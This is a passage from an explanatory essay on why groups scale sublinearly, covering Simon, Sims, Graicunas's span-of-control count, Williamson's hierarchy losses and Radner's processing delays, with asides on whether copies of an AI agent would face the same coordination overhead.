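# Coordination overhead: why groups of people multiply thinking less than in proportion, and whether copies of an AI would do better

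## What does it mean to say that coordination limits a group's thinking?

Coordination overhead is the time and effort that members of a group spend on dividing work, communicating, waiting, combining results and resolving conflicts, rather than on the task itself. It is one of the main reasons a hundred people seldom do a hundred times as much thinking as one person. Economists, management scholars and software engineers have studied it in human organizations. It now also matters to people who build AI systems, because companies run many instances of one system side by side as a team, and these teams may not have the same overhead as human ones.

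An early case is the set of mathematical tables that the French government commissioned in the 1790s from the engineer Gaspard de Prony, head of the national land survey. The government wanted logarithms and trigonometric values to go with its new decimal measures, and asked for the greatest monument to calculation ever executed "or even conceived". In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a notice read in 1824, de Prony recalled that he could not hope to live long enough to finish with the methods of earlier table-makers. Then, in a bookshop, he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour, which uses pin-making as an example, and decided to manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins.

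De Prony sorted his workers by skill. Four or five mathematicians did the analysis and calculated some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting values, which they wrote along the top line of large ruled sheets. Seventy or eighty people, who needed only to add, subtract and write legibly, filled in the other ninety-nine lines, each doing 900 to 1,000 sums a day. By his account, the workshop produced about 2.3 million numbers in under two years, and about 99 per cent of them came from this routine work.

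The group gave him more working hours than he had left in his life. It also let him use scarce knowledge sparingly, since the mathematicians spent no time on additions that almost anyone could do. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, thought this was the most important advantage of dividing labour. He argued in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* that it lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs.

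In return, somebody had to rule the sheets, prepare the starting lines, hand them out and collect them. The calculators in the middle group also compared two sets of results that the workers had computed independently, as Babbage described in a letter, so half of all the adding went into checking. (A careful person working alone would have checked too, so only part of this extra work came from working in a group.) Passing results from one person to another also risked introducing errors. When a minister asked for a short, portable copy of the tables, de Prony expected copyists to make mistakes that would take a long time to find. He had the workshop compute the short tables afresh, in duplicate, which took nine days, whereas extracting them from the big tables would have taken many months.

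### Bounded rationality

De Prony was short of time, but he knew exactly what he wanted and how to get it. Few decisions are that clear. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the American social scientist Herbert Simon studied how organizations make decisions when people also lack knowledge and the ability to calculate. Economists of the day reasoned about an idealized "economic man", who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him, has complete information about his options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can solve whatever optimization problem picks out the best one. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon summed up the failures he had described in the book: real people do not know all the alternatives, are unsure about events outside their control, and cannot calculate what would follow from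 each choice. Bounded rationality, a term he introduced in 1957, is decision-making by agents who settle for options that are good enough because their knowledge, time and computing power are limited.

Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. His 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, describes the idea without yet using the word, and one of its examples is the sale of a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A fully rational seller would set today's acceptance price equal to the price she could expect if she refused today and chose optimally on every later day. To calculate it, she would work backward from the last day she could sell, and she would need the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Hardly anyone has that information. An ordinary seller starts with a high price, adjusts it up or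 down as offers come in, and accepts an offer once it is high enough.

Computation can be the obstacle even when no information is hidden. In chess both players see the whole board, yet eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. Simon analyzed two middle-game positions the way he believed good players do, by looking for a line that led to a clearly won position and stopping once he found one. He had to examine fewer than a hundred lines in each. This rough experiment, reported in a footnote, gives an idea of how much less a person has to search when they give up looking for the best move.

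A person can satisfice alone. In his Nobel lecture, Simon also described a second way to simplify decisions, which is to divide them among specialists and coordinate their work through communication and authority. He concluded that modern organizations are "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". Simon had earlier written in *Administrative Behavior*, in a passage quoted by Simonsen (1994) in *Herbert A. Simon*, that if human rationality had no limits, administrative theory would consist only of the advice always to pick the best alternative.

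Simonsen lists the five ways that, according to Simon, an organization guides its members: it divides the work, sets standard practices, passes decisions down, keeps channels of communication open and trains people. Each of these takes up working hours, and every message also takes up some of a reader's scarce attention.

Dividing a decision among specialists also means, less obviously, that each comes to see only part of the problem. Simon ran into this in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where the school board and the public works department managed the playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose and did not appear to be competing for power, but they argued continually over how to split spending between maintenance and supervising play. One saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the other saw it as a place where children could play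 together with adult help. Some twenty years later, Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, looked at how business executives had read the same case study. Sales and accounting executives found a sales problem in it, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organization.

*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), a critical essay, argues that Simon was much too hopeful about coordination. He wrote that members of an organization are expected to orient their behaviour toward its objectives, and the essay objects that this assumes what needs explaining. Simon had praised the way the British designed a battleship after the First World War, with experts of every kind contributing and no trouble from the lines of authority. The essay counters with an example from the Second World War, when Frederick Lindemann interfered with Patrick Blackett's efforts to apply scientific analysis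 to the hunt for submarines. The essay is right that Simon paid too little attention to people's careers and rivalries. But by Simon's account, the Milwaukee officials fell out without any rivalry, because each knew a different half of the matter. Removing conflicts of interest would not remove that source of coordination overhead.

### Overhead, speedup and sublinear scaling

Suppose, as an invented example, that one translator needs 60 hours for a long manual. Three translators each spend 20 hours translating a third of it and 5 hours agreeing on terms, waiting for answers and smoothing the joins between the parts, so they finish after 25 hours. The speedup is the time one worker needs for a task divided by the time the group needs, here 60 ÷ 25, or 2.4. If six translators each spend 10 hours translating and 6 hours coordinating, they finish after 16 hours, a speedup of 3.75.

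| Translators | Translating (hours each) | Coordinating (hours each) | Finished after (hours) | Speedup | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 2.4 | 75 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 3.75 | 96 |

Going from three translators to six doubles the group but multiplies the speedup by only about 1.56. This is sublinear scaling, in which output grows by a smaller factor than the number of workers. Each person spends only one more hour coordinating, but the overhead rises from a fifth of all the hours worked to more than a third, because each person's share of the translating has halved. If coordinating time grows faster than that share shrinks, extra people make the job take longer. The software engineer Frederick Brooks warned of this effect in late projects.

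But overhead does not have to grow like this. Babbage's book describes how an expanding factory soon needs an accounts department, with clerks to pay the workers and check that they arrive on time. It also notes that a custom-house clerk spends nearly as long on a tax refund of a few shillings as on one of several thousand pounds. A large firm can spread such costs over more goods. The data available to Simon in 1978 indicated that in many industries the cost of producing a unit stayed flat or fell at the largest scales. On the face of it, this is evidence against the view that large groups must be inefficient.

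### Three meanings of "more"

Asking what the larger group is supposed to produce removes much of the awkwardness. Figures on unit cost describe firms that make many separate things, where a bigger workforce gets more tasks done at once. De Prony's sheets were separate tasks too. Once a sheet had its top line, one person could fill in the rest without talking to anybody, so twice as many people could fill about twice as many sheets. This would have held only while the seven or eight calculators above them kept up, and each was already supplying about ten people.

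Adding people does not necessarily get one task done sooner. Within a sheet, the workers made each line by adding to or subtracting from the line before it, so a second person on the same sheet would mostly have waited. Sometimes extra people are useful only if they speed up a particular task. In the late 1750s Nicole-Reine Lepaute and two colleagues set out to calculate when Halley's comet would return, and their forecast would be worth little once the comet had arrived. In a recollection that appears in Cosmos' *The comet calculator*, one of the colleagues, Lalande, said that they calculated from dawn to dusk for six months, sometimes even during meals, and that he could not have completed the work without Lepaute. They forecast a date in mid-April 1759. Extra people computing the orbits of other comets would have added to astronomy but would not have helped the three finish in time.

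A larger group might also solve harder problems, ones that no member could solve alone in any amount of time. Simply adding people can be almost useless for this. If all eight billion people alive divided the chess sequences that Simon counted equally, each would still have more than a hundred trillion to go through. A better way of searching made the position manageable, and a single player can use it. Similarly, eighty more adders would not have helped de Prony's original eighty come up with his formulas. A group can still solve problems that its members could not solve alone when one of them knows something another doesn't. But speedup can't measure that gain, because a lone worker would never finish, which leaves no solo time to compare with the group's.

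Evidence about one of these gains therefore does not show whether a group makes the others. A team that answers ten times as many customer queries as one person may be no faster at answering a single difficult query, and may fail on exactly the queries that none of its members could answer alone.

### People and copies

People can do far more than they could in de Prony's day, though human brains have hardly changed. Better instruments, cheap printing and schooling account for some of that growth. Much of the rest came from institutions, which let many people work together on something too large for any one of them. Coordination overhead limits this growth because a group can reach a size at which the next member takes up as much of the others' time as he or she contributes.

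Babbage hoped to replace most of de Prony's ninety-six calculators with a calculating engine. He estimated that only twelve people would still be needed, to settle the formulas, prepare the starting numbers and tend the machine. The engine would have done the adding, which was the easiest part to divide, and left the planning to humans. An AI agent, a language model that works toward a goal over many steps with tools such as a file editor, can also plan, and a company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. Some writers argue that such copies would avoid much of the coordination overhead that limits human groups, because they start from the same training and can share what they learn more easily than people can.

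The copies would still be bounded minds in Simon's sense. None could know or calculate everything, so they would still have to split large problems and combine the results. How much they could outperform people depends on where coordination overhead comes from. Some of it comes from human minds, which learn separately, forget, talk slowly and compete with one another. The rest comes from the work itself, as when nobody can begin a line of a table until the line above it is finished, and copying the worker would not remove that delay.

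## Why does attention run short when information is plentiful?

Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", as Herbert Simon put it in his 1971 lecture "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) quotes the lecture at length, including its opening analogy, in which Simon's neighbours buy their daughter two rabbits. The rabbits turn out to be male and female, and the neighbourhood is soon rich in rabbits and therefore poor in lettuce. In the same way, a reader with more information has no more hours to spend on it, so somebody has to decide what gets the reader's attention.

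Simon then asked whose time information takes up. If an email takes ten minutes to write and two minutes to read, and goes to sixty people, its readers spend two hours on it in total. The sender spends only ten minutes and has little reason to hold back. Simon told his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the value of their reading time. The result usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

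Organizations make the same mistake with machines. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes the lecture's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could cope with the larger volume.

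Simon proposed a test for anything new that handles information in an organization, whether a computer or a department. It reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to receive than it puts out. Little's *Information and Attention* quotes the two ways of doing this: a system can store material that other people would otherwise have to take in, or it can convert that material into something that takes less time to read. Simon thought the crucial question was how much information a system would let its designers withhold, which for the line printers was none. He thought designers had it backwards when they began, as they usually do, with the information a system would supply.

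### Forty reports and ten hours

Suppose a manager has ten hours a week for reading, and each person under her writes a weekly report that takes an hour to read properly. With five reports, she has time to reread the puzzling ones. Ten reports fill her time exactly. With forty, she can read a quarter of them in full or give each one fifteen minutes, so she asks for summaries that take ten minutes each to read.

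| Reports a week | Time to read them in full | Time to read the summaries | Time left for full reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 h | 50 min | 9 h 10 min |
| 10 | 10 h | 1 h 40 min | 8 h 20 min |
| 40 | 40 h | 6 h 40 min | 3 h 20 min |

With forty people, she can now read everyone's summary and still read three reports in full. But sixty summaries would fill her ten hours again, so summarizing has only raised the limit from ten people to sixty.

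Somebody also has to write the summaries. If an assistant does it, he spends forty hours, a full working week, reading before he starts writing. The organization now puts more time into the reports than it would if the manager could read them all herself. This can still be worthwhile, because her time is scarcer than his. The assistant also passes Simon's test, because he takes in forty hours of reading and hands on less than seven. But if she forwards the digest to nine colleagues who never saw the reports, ten people each read for six hours and forty minutes, nearly sixty-seven hours in all, and the assistant fails the test even though his own work hasn't changed.

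The losses from summarizing are harder to count. Suppose two of the forty reports mention that the same supplier delivered a week late. Neither author suffered much from the delay, so both leave it out of their summaries. The manager might have noticed that the supplier was in trouble if she had read both reports in full. Part of her difficulty is a human limit, since a faster reader would get through more reports in ten hours. The rest comes from the work, because someone has to see both mentions to connect them.

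### Choosing what to learn

The economist Christopher Sims, in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), put scarce attention into mathematical form. The decision-maker in his theory can respond to events only through a channel of limited capacity, in the sense that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined for communication lines. She therefore has to choose what to learn as well as what to do:

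The decision-maker chooses a signal *S* about the state of the world *X* to maximize the expected payoff, subject to *I*(*X*; *S*) ≤ *κ*.

The cap on her attention is *κ*. The mutual information, *I*(*X*; *S*), is the average amount by which the signal reduces her uncertainty about the world. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a delay has eight equally likely causes, she needs three bits to find the right one. A report that narrows the list to two causes gives her two bits. If her cap is two bits, she has to act without knowing which of the two it is. In *Rational Inattention* (2006), Sims says that researchers use this measure less for its mathematical elegance than because it proved exactly right for studying physical channels.

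The cap can make it sensible to ignore some things completely. Suppose the manager has to forecast two costs, and her guesses are typically off by $4,000 for the first and $1,000 for the second. In the standard textbook case, where errors follow a bell curve, each bit she takes in about a cost halves her typical error. She can take in two bits and wants to minimize the sum of the squared errors. If she uses one bit on each cost, the errors fall to $2,000 and $500, and their squares add up to 4.25 million. If she uses both on the first, each error is $1,000 and the sum is only 2 million. So she should ignore the figures for the second cost, even if they are on her desk.

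The theory also predicts slow and partial responses. If she used a single bit to track the first cost, she would on average adjust for only three quarters of any change in it, because she cannot fully separate a real change from the error in her picture. For choices between distinct options, *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) shows that the best use of limited attention makes behaviour partly random, so she would sometimes act and sometimes not in the same situation. The theory also suggests valuing each bit by what the manager's attention would be worth in her other tasks. A busier manager should therefore know less about each task.

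In *Rational inattention and monetary economics*, Sims hopes that limited attention can give a single explanation for several of the delays that economists observe in markets. But a delay is weak evidence for the theory, because his 2003 paper shows that limited attention has effects very similar to those of adjustment costs. A firm that is slow to raise its prices may be inattentive, or may just find new price lists expensive.

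Sims's decision-maker also starts out knowing more than Simon's. She takes in little information, but she picks the best possible signal, which requires her to know in advance how uncertain each cost is. A manager with bounded rationality would have to use some of her attention to find that out.

### Where the hours go

For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020) had interviewers telephone the chief executives of 1,114 manufacturing firms in six countries, or their assistants, every morning and evening for a week. The interviewers recorded every activity that lasted longer than fifteen minutes, 42,233 in all. The average executive worked fifty hours and spent about thirty-five of them (70 per cent) dealing with other people in meetings, on site visits, by phone or by email. The other fifteen hours went on activities that supported these contacts, such as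 travelling to meetings and preparing for them.

Executives varied widely around these averages. Those in the bottom quarter spent just over 40 per cent of their time in meetings, and those in the top quarter spent 65 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the eligible firms took part, and all were manufacturers, so the results might differ for a bank or a software company.

Nearly all of this time counts as coordination overhead, but it is not necessarily wasted, because bringing people together is much of a chief executive's job. Executives who favoured large meetings with senior colleagues from several departments over one-to-one talks with production staff tended to run firms that sold more with the same labour and capital. Bandiera and colleagues warn that this style would not suit every firm.

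The executives also kept a good deal of control over their days. They spent only 4 per cent of their time on emergencies and cancelled just under a tenth of what they had planned. Many had help with this, and in more than half the cases an assistant answered the researchers' calls.

A diary that records only activities of fifteen minutes or more cannot show short interruptions. The recent figures on those come from companies with something to sell. Microsoft's *Breaking down the infinite workday* (2025) uses data from the company's own office software and recommends AI as a remedy for the overload it describes. It reports that in the year to February 2025 the average worker received 117 emails and 153 chat messages a day, and that a meeting, email or message interrupted employees every two minutes, or 275 times a day. According to a note on method at the end, the interruption figures cover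 only the fifth of users who were interrupted most, and the 275 is a count over twenty-four hours.

News coverage dropped the note. Axios' *Welcome to the "infinite workday"* (2025) told its readers that knowledge workers are interrupted 275 times during the official eight-hour day. Anyone who read only the story would take the busiest fifth for the typical office worker, which is the kind of loss the manager risks with her forty summaries. (The original has a puzzle of its own. The average worker's emails and chats add up to 270, almost as many as the busiest fifth's 275, which is hard to believe if Microsoft counted the same things in the same way.)

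*2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), a report by ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors staff, draws on data from 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies. It found the average spell of focused work lasted 13 minutes and 7 seconds in 2025, 9 per cent less than in 2023, while collaboration rose by 34 per cent. Neither company studied a random sample of workers, and both gain if employers worry about overload. Their data are good evidence that office workers receive a great many messages, but poor evidence of how much less work gets done as a result.

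### Would better filters solve the problem?

Search engines, inbox rules and AI summaries are all meant to choose what people read, and one large experiment suggests that they can do some of this. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft's assistant Copilot, which can summarize email threads and flag messages that need a reply. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which supplied the data.

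Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks cut this by 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent. Among everyone offered it, the average saving was 1.3 hours, because many rarely used it. Time in meetings did not change, even though workers used Copilot most in video meetings. Unlike email, which a worker can get through faster on her own, a meeting can be shortened only if the others agree.

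ActivTrak's figures point in the opposite direction. The 10,584 users it studied spent 104 per cent more time on email and 145 per cent more on chat in the 180 days after they took up AI tools than in the 180 days before. The randomized trial is much better evidence, because ActivTrak mentions no comparison group and people may well start using AI just as their work picks up. In ActivTrak's wider data, the average working day became nine minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025, which makes it hard to believe that AI doubled everyone's time on email.

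However, the trial could not show what happens when everyone has such an assistant. For the median worker, only about 12 per cent of the team had one, so most of the people who wrote to her still wrote at their old speed. Dillon and colleagues found few differences among workers who had more colleagues with an assistant, but no firm could buy more than 300 licences. If drafting becomes faster for everybody, people may send more, and the extra mail could use up the hours the summaries saved. Assistants have also become much better at both reading and writing since the trial ended in October 2024.

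Someone also has to decide what a filter lets through. The manager with forty reports could have software pass on only those that mention a cost overrun or a missed deadline, but she would have to think of those rules and revise them when the business changed. To learn what they miss, she would have to read some of the rejected reports, and reading four a week would take four of her ten hours. She would probably still miss the late supplier, because she would have to happen to pick both of the right reports in the same week. The rules wouldn't catch it either, since nobody knew to ask about suppliers. Sims's formula leaves this problem out because it assumes the decision-maker knows from the start everything that might happen and how likely it is.

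Giving her everything would be no safer, because she would miss the supplier in a report she did not read, just as she would if a filter had left it out. The economist Martin Shubik, who spoke alongside Simon in 1971, pointed out that full accounts do not protect ordinary shareholders, and that a swindler can hide things in footnotes they do not understand.

The political scientist Karl Deutsch, another speaker, thought Simon was too keen to throw information away. As Caulfield recounts, Deutsch described attention as a series of steps in which a person notices something, keeps track of it, works out what it resembles, chooses a response, carries it out and learns from the result. Most of these steps draw on memory, and if a filter has discarded yesterday's small delay, no one can compare it with today's. Deutsch proposed accepting some redundancy, so that information could reach people by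 more than one route and no single bottleneck could stop it.

Redundancy also takes attention, since a second assistant who reads all forty reports needs another forty-hour week. If each assistant overlooks one important item in ten, and their oversights are independent, together they would miss only one in a hundred. But two assistants with the same training and the same idea of what matters could both skip the late supplier, and the second week of reading would then catch almost nothing the first had missed.

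## How many people can one manager direct?

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. Each person takes up some of the manager's attention, and early writers on management thought there must be a right number. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that the average human brain works best when it has three to six other brains to handle, and that six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. At about the same time, the president of General Electric, who had eight or nine people reporting to him, said over dinner that this was too many and that he was cutting the number to four or five.

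Both men relied on experience. In 1933 V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to prove the point with arithmetic in a short paper that Gulick, Urwick and colleagues reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937).

### Graicunas's count

Graicunas thought managers underestimate their load because they count only their subordinates and not the relationships involved. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He can speak to each of them alone, which makes two direct single relationships. He can also speak to Dick with Harry present, or to Harry with Dick present, and each man behaves differently in front of the other. Graicunas counted these as two direct group relationships. Finally, Tom has to bear in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick if they are to work together while he is away, which adds two cross relationships. A manager with only two subordinates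 therefore has six relationships to think about.

With *n* subordinates, the three kinds add up as follows:

- There are *n* direct single relationships.
- There are *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships, because each subordinate has an opinion of each of the *n* − 1 others.
- There are *n*(2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1) direct group relationships. Each subordinate can meet the manager in the company of any selection of the other *n* − 1 people. There are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> such selections, but one of them is empty, and that is the meeting alone that the first line already counts.

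The total is *n*(2<sup>*n*−1</sup> + *n* − 1). Graicunas also worked out a smaller total that counts each pair and each group only once.

| Subordinates | Direct single | Cross | Direct group | Total | Total if each pair and group counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 78 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 | 283 |
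| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 | 4,161 |

A fifth subordinate takes the total from 44 to 100. Graicunas concluded that, except in routine work, nobody should supervise more than five people, and most probably only four. He thought the rapid growth of the total explained many notorious military disasters.

The formula itself contains no limit, though. To get one, Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates. So he put the answer in at the start. (By the same assumption even five people would be too many, since they have 20 and 75.)

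Graicunas also counted possible relationships, which need not create any work for the manager. A manager with eight subordinates could meet with 247 different groups of two or more, and spending a quarter of an hour with each would take nearly 62 hours. No manager does this, because most of those groups have no reason to meet and a single meeting of all eight can settle a great deal. Graicunas admitted that he could not weigh one kind of relationship against another, and counted them all to be safe. For an AI team with one lead and 999 helpers, discussed later, his total would have 304 digits.

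His exception for routine work has held up better than his rule. He saw that a manager's load depends on how closely the subordinates' jobs are connected. A British general commanding an infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. The general could manage six because many of the interactions the formula counts never took place.

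### Simon's objection

Narrow spans create more levels of management, a drawback Simon pointed out in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946). He compared the principles of management to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. The advice to keep spans small conflicts with the equally plausible advice to limit the number of levels a matter must pass through before anyone acts on it.

Simon illustrated this with two opposite proposals for the same small health department, each of which sounds sensible on its own. In the first, eleven employees report directly to the health officer, who is overwhelmed by detail, and the remedy is to appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse as an intermediate level. In the second, the department already has those posts. Approvals are slow, and the four best-trained of the twelve employees spend their time on administration, so the remedy is to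 abolish the two posts and have nine people report to the health officer.

Simon also complained that advocates of small spans had suggested three, five or even eleven without explaining how they chose the number. This was slightly unfair to Graicunas, who had given an explanation, though a poor one, in a book that Simon cites.

The table shows this conflict in a company with 1,000 workers. It assumes that no manager directs more people than the span allows, that managers only manage, and that a question between two workers has to travel up to the first boss they share and back down.

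| Span | Managers at each level, from the bottom | All managers | Hand-overs on the longest route between two workers | Manager's time per subordinate in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200, 40, 8, 2, 1 | 251 | 10 | 8 h |
| 10 | 100, 10, 1 | 111 | 6 | 4 h |
| 30 | 34, 2, 1 | 37 | 6 | 1 h 20 min |

At a span of five, the company needs a manager for every four workers, and a question may change hands ten times. Raising the span to thirty saves more than two hundred salaries but leaves each subordinate with little more than an hour of the manager's week. Going from ten to thirty doesn't remove a level, because thirty managers with thirty workers each cover only 900 of the company's workers. One level would disappear if the person at the top had 34 direct reports.

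Simon wanted researchers to find out how much weight to give each of these costs. Economists later built models of the problem, which differ mainly in what a hierarchy is for.

### What gets lost or delayed between levels

The economist Oliver Williamson treated a hierarchy as a chain that passes orders down and information up. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) assumes that a subordinate carries out only a fraction *α* of what the superior intends, and that these losses multiply. If each hand-over loses a tenth, about two thirds of the original intention survives after four hand-overs (0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.656).

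*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) revisits the model and describes the experiments Williamson had in mind. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass on stories and pictures in a chain. In one chain, eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous sketch, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. The participants were often quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

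Williamson used this loss to explain why firms stop growing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker produces $150 a day if orders arrive intact, and costs $100 a day including a share of the managers' pay. With a span of ten and *α* = 0.9:

| Workers | Hand-overs | Output per worker | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | $121.50 | $2,150 |
| 1,000 | 3 | $109.35 | $9,350 |
| 10,000 | 4 | $98.42 | −$15,850 |

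Each extra level multiplies the workforce by ten but output by only nine, and the fourth hand-over turns a profit into a loss.

In this model, the widest possible span is not always best. A manager with fewer subordinates has longer to explain things to each, so *α* should be higher. In the company with 1,000 workers, a span of ten keeps 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73 per cent, of the top manager's intentions. A span of five needs five hand-overs, so it would keep more only if each hand-over kept more than about 94 per cent. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn agree that either a wider or a narrower span can be better.

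The compounding is the weakest part of the argument. A manager can correct a misunderstanding before it spreads by asking to hear an order repeated, although this takes time, and a chief executive can write to everybody at once. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz objected in 1978 that the limit depends on how supervision works, and that it disappears if employees cannot tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss this objection in a footnote, saying that other economists have refuted it mathematically.

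Real hierarchies are deeper than a loss of a tenth per level would seem to allow. In *Corporate Hierarchy* (2025), Ewens and Giroud used millions of online résumés to estimate the number of layers in more than 3,100 US public companies, and found an average of ten. If each of the nine hand-overs lost a tenth, less than 39 per cent of what the top managers intended would reach the bottom. Yet companies with more layers earned more on their assets, although they also had higher overheads and lower revenue per employee. The layers may not have caused the higher returns. The method also infers ranks from how people move between jobs, and orders may skip some ranks. But most of these companies must either lose far less than a tenth at each hand-over or have ways of bypassing the chain of command.

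Even messages that arrive intact can arrive late. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modeled managers as processors of limited capacity and judged a hierarchy by its number of managers and the delay between receiving information and acting on it. In the simplest case, managers add up figures. Suppose 64 branches send in their sales, and a manager takes one minute to add a number to a running total. Eight managers can each add eight figures in eight minutes. They then pair off, and one manager in each pair adds the other's total to his own, reducing the eight totals to four. Repeating this step leaves two totals, then one.

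| Managers | Adding figures (min) | Combining totals (min) | Delay (min) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 32 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9.1 |

Adding managers beyond 32 doesn't make the job any faster. The pyramid of an organization chart is slower than this arrangement. If a ninth manager were placed above the eight and added their totals one by one, the job would take sixteen minutes instead of eleven.

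A grand total can't be calculated until its subtotals are known, so copies of an AI would need the same rounds of combining results as people would, however quickly the copies finished each one.

Waiting also makes information stale. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, count this as a cost of size, because a large organization that is still working through old figures makes less use of recent ones. They weigh this cost against two advantages of size, pooling different risks and sharing information and its costs. They also explain that an organization may hire more managers to handle tasks that arrive faster, even when no single task gets done sooner.

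### When it pays to pass work on

In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont treat absorbing information as the time-consuming part of communication, and suppose that people do it faster if they specialize in one kind of information. Say a generalist needs ten minutes to deal with a contract, while a specialist can extract what matters in six. If a colleague can absorb the specialist's summary in three minutes, the two of them spend nine minutes in total, one fewer than the generalist. If the summary takes five minutes to absorb, the total rises to eleven, and the generalist should do the whole job alone.

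In Bolton and Dewatripont's model, the best networks are centralized, and people hand tasks to subordinates only when they have too much to do themselves. In the working-paper version, they stress that a firm can also reduce the burden of communication by deciding who should communicate regularly with whom. Graicunas had treated every possible relationship as an unavoidable burden, but in this model a firm can choose not to have most of them.

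In Luis Garicano's model, published in 2000, managers instead solve the problems that the people below them can't. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg explain in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (2014) that knowledge can be reused, but the person who has it has limited time. Teaching everyone to handle rare problems would be wasteful, so workers learn to solve the common ones and send the rest up. Experts at the next level solve what they can and pass on the remainder, so the hardest problems end up at the top.

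If all of an expert's time goes on helping, the span follows from a simple division:

Span = expert's working time ÷ (unsolved problems per worker × time the expert needs for each)

Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day and can solve nine of them, and an expert needs fifteen minutes to help with the tenth. In an eight-hour day the expert can support 32 workers. If the workers could solve only eight problems in ten, the expert could support only 16. The company could raise the number back to 32 by training all the workers better, but it has to weigh the cost of that against the cost of hiring another expert.

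In this account, the hierarchy exists because people are expensive to teach. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they would have much less reason to send hard problems to a more knowledgeable boss.

### How many people managers have

Chief executives' spans have become much wider since the president of General Electric wanted to cut his. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf (2006) studied a consulting firm's surveys of about 300 US companies from 1986 to 1999 and found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose over that period. In *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, Guadalupe, Li and Wulf found that this number had doubled in large US firms since the mid-1980s.

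Most of the newcomers were functional managers, who run one activity, such as finance, for the whole company, whereas a general manager runs a whole business. Chief executives took on more functional managers even though Graicunas had expected this kind of specialization to make small spans more necessary, because functional managers constantly have to deal with one another. Guadalupe and colleagues examine whether the change accompanied investment in information technology and the gains from coordinating across a whole company. If it did, the extra dealings between managers would be the purpose of the change.

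Among managers generally in the United States, the median number of direct reports in 2025 was five to six, according to data from Gallup, the polling company, reported in Allwork.Space's *Managers Are Being Stretched Thin as Average Team Size Jumps to 12* (2026). The average was 12.1, two or three times as many as Graicunas allowed. It was up from 10.9 in 2024 and had risen by nearly half since Gallup first measured it in 2013. About two thirds of managers had fewer than ten reports, but 13 per cent had 25 or more, and growth among these very large teams pulled up the average.

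Even when managers average twelve subordinates, most of them may have small teams while a large share of workers are in big ones. For example, if nine managers have six subordinates each and a tenth has 66, the average is twelve, but more than half of the 120 subordinates work for the tenth.

Small companies have moved in the same direction. *The Manager Mass Exodus* (Terrazas, 2025) used payroll records from 8,500 US businesses with up to 500 employees, all customers of the payroll company Gusto. These businesses had roughly three non-managers per manager in 2019 and nearly six by late 2024. This ratio differs slightly from Gallup's measure because it doesn't count managers among the people being managed. For the 1,000-worker company with a span of ten, it would be nine rather than ten.

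### Why the number varies

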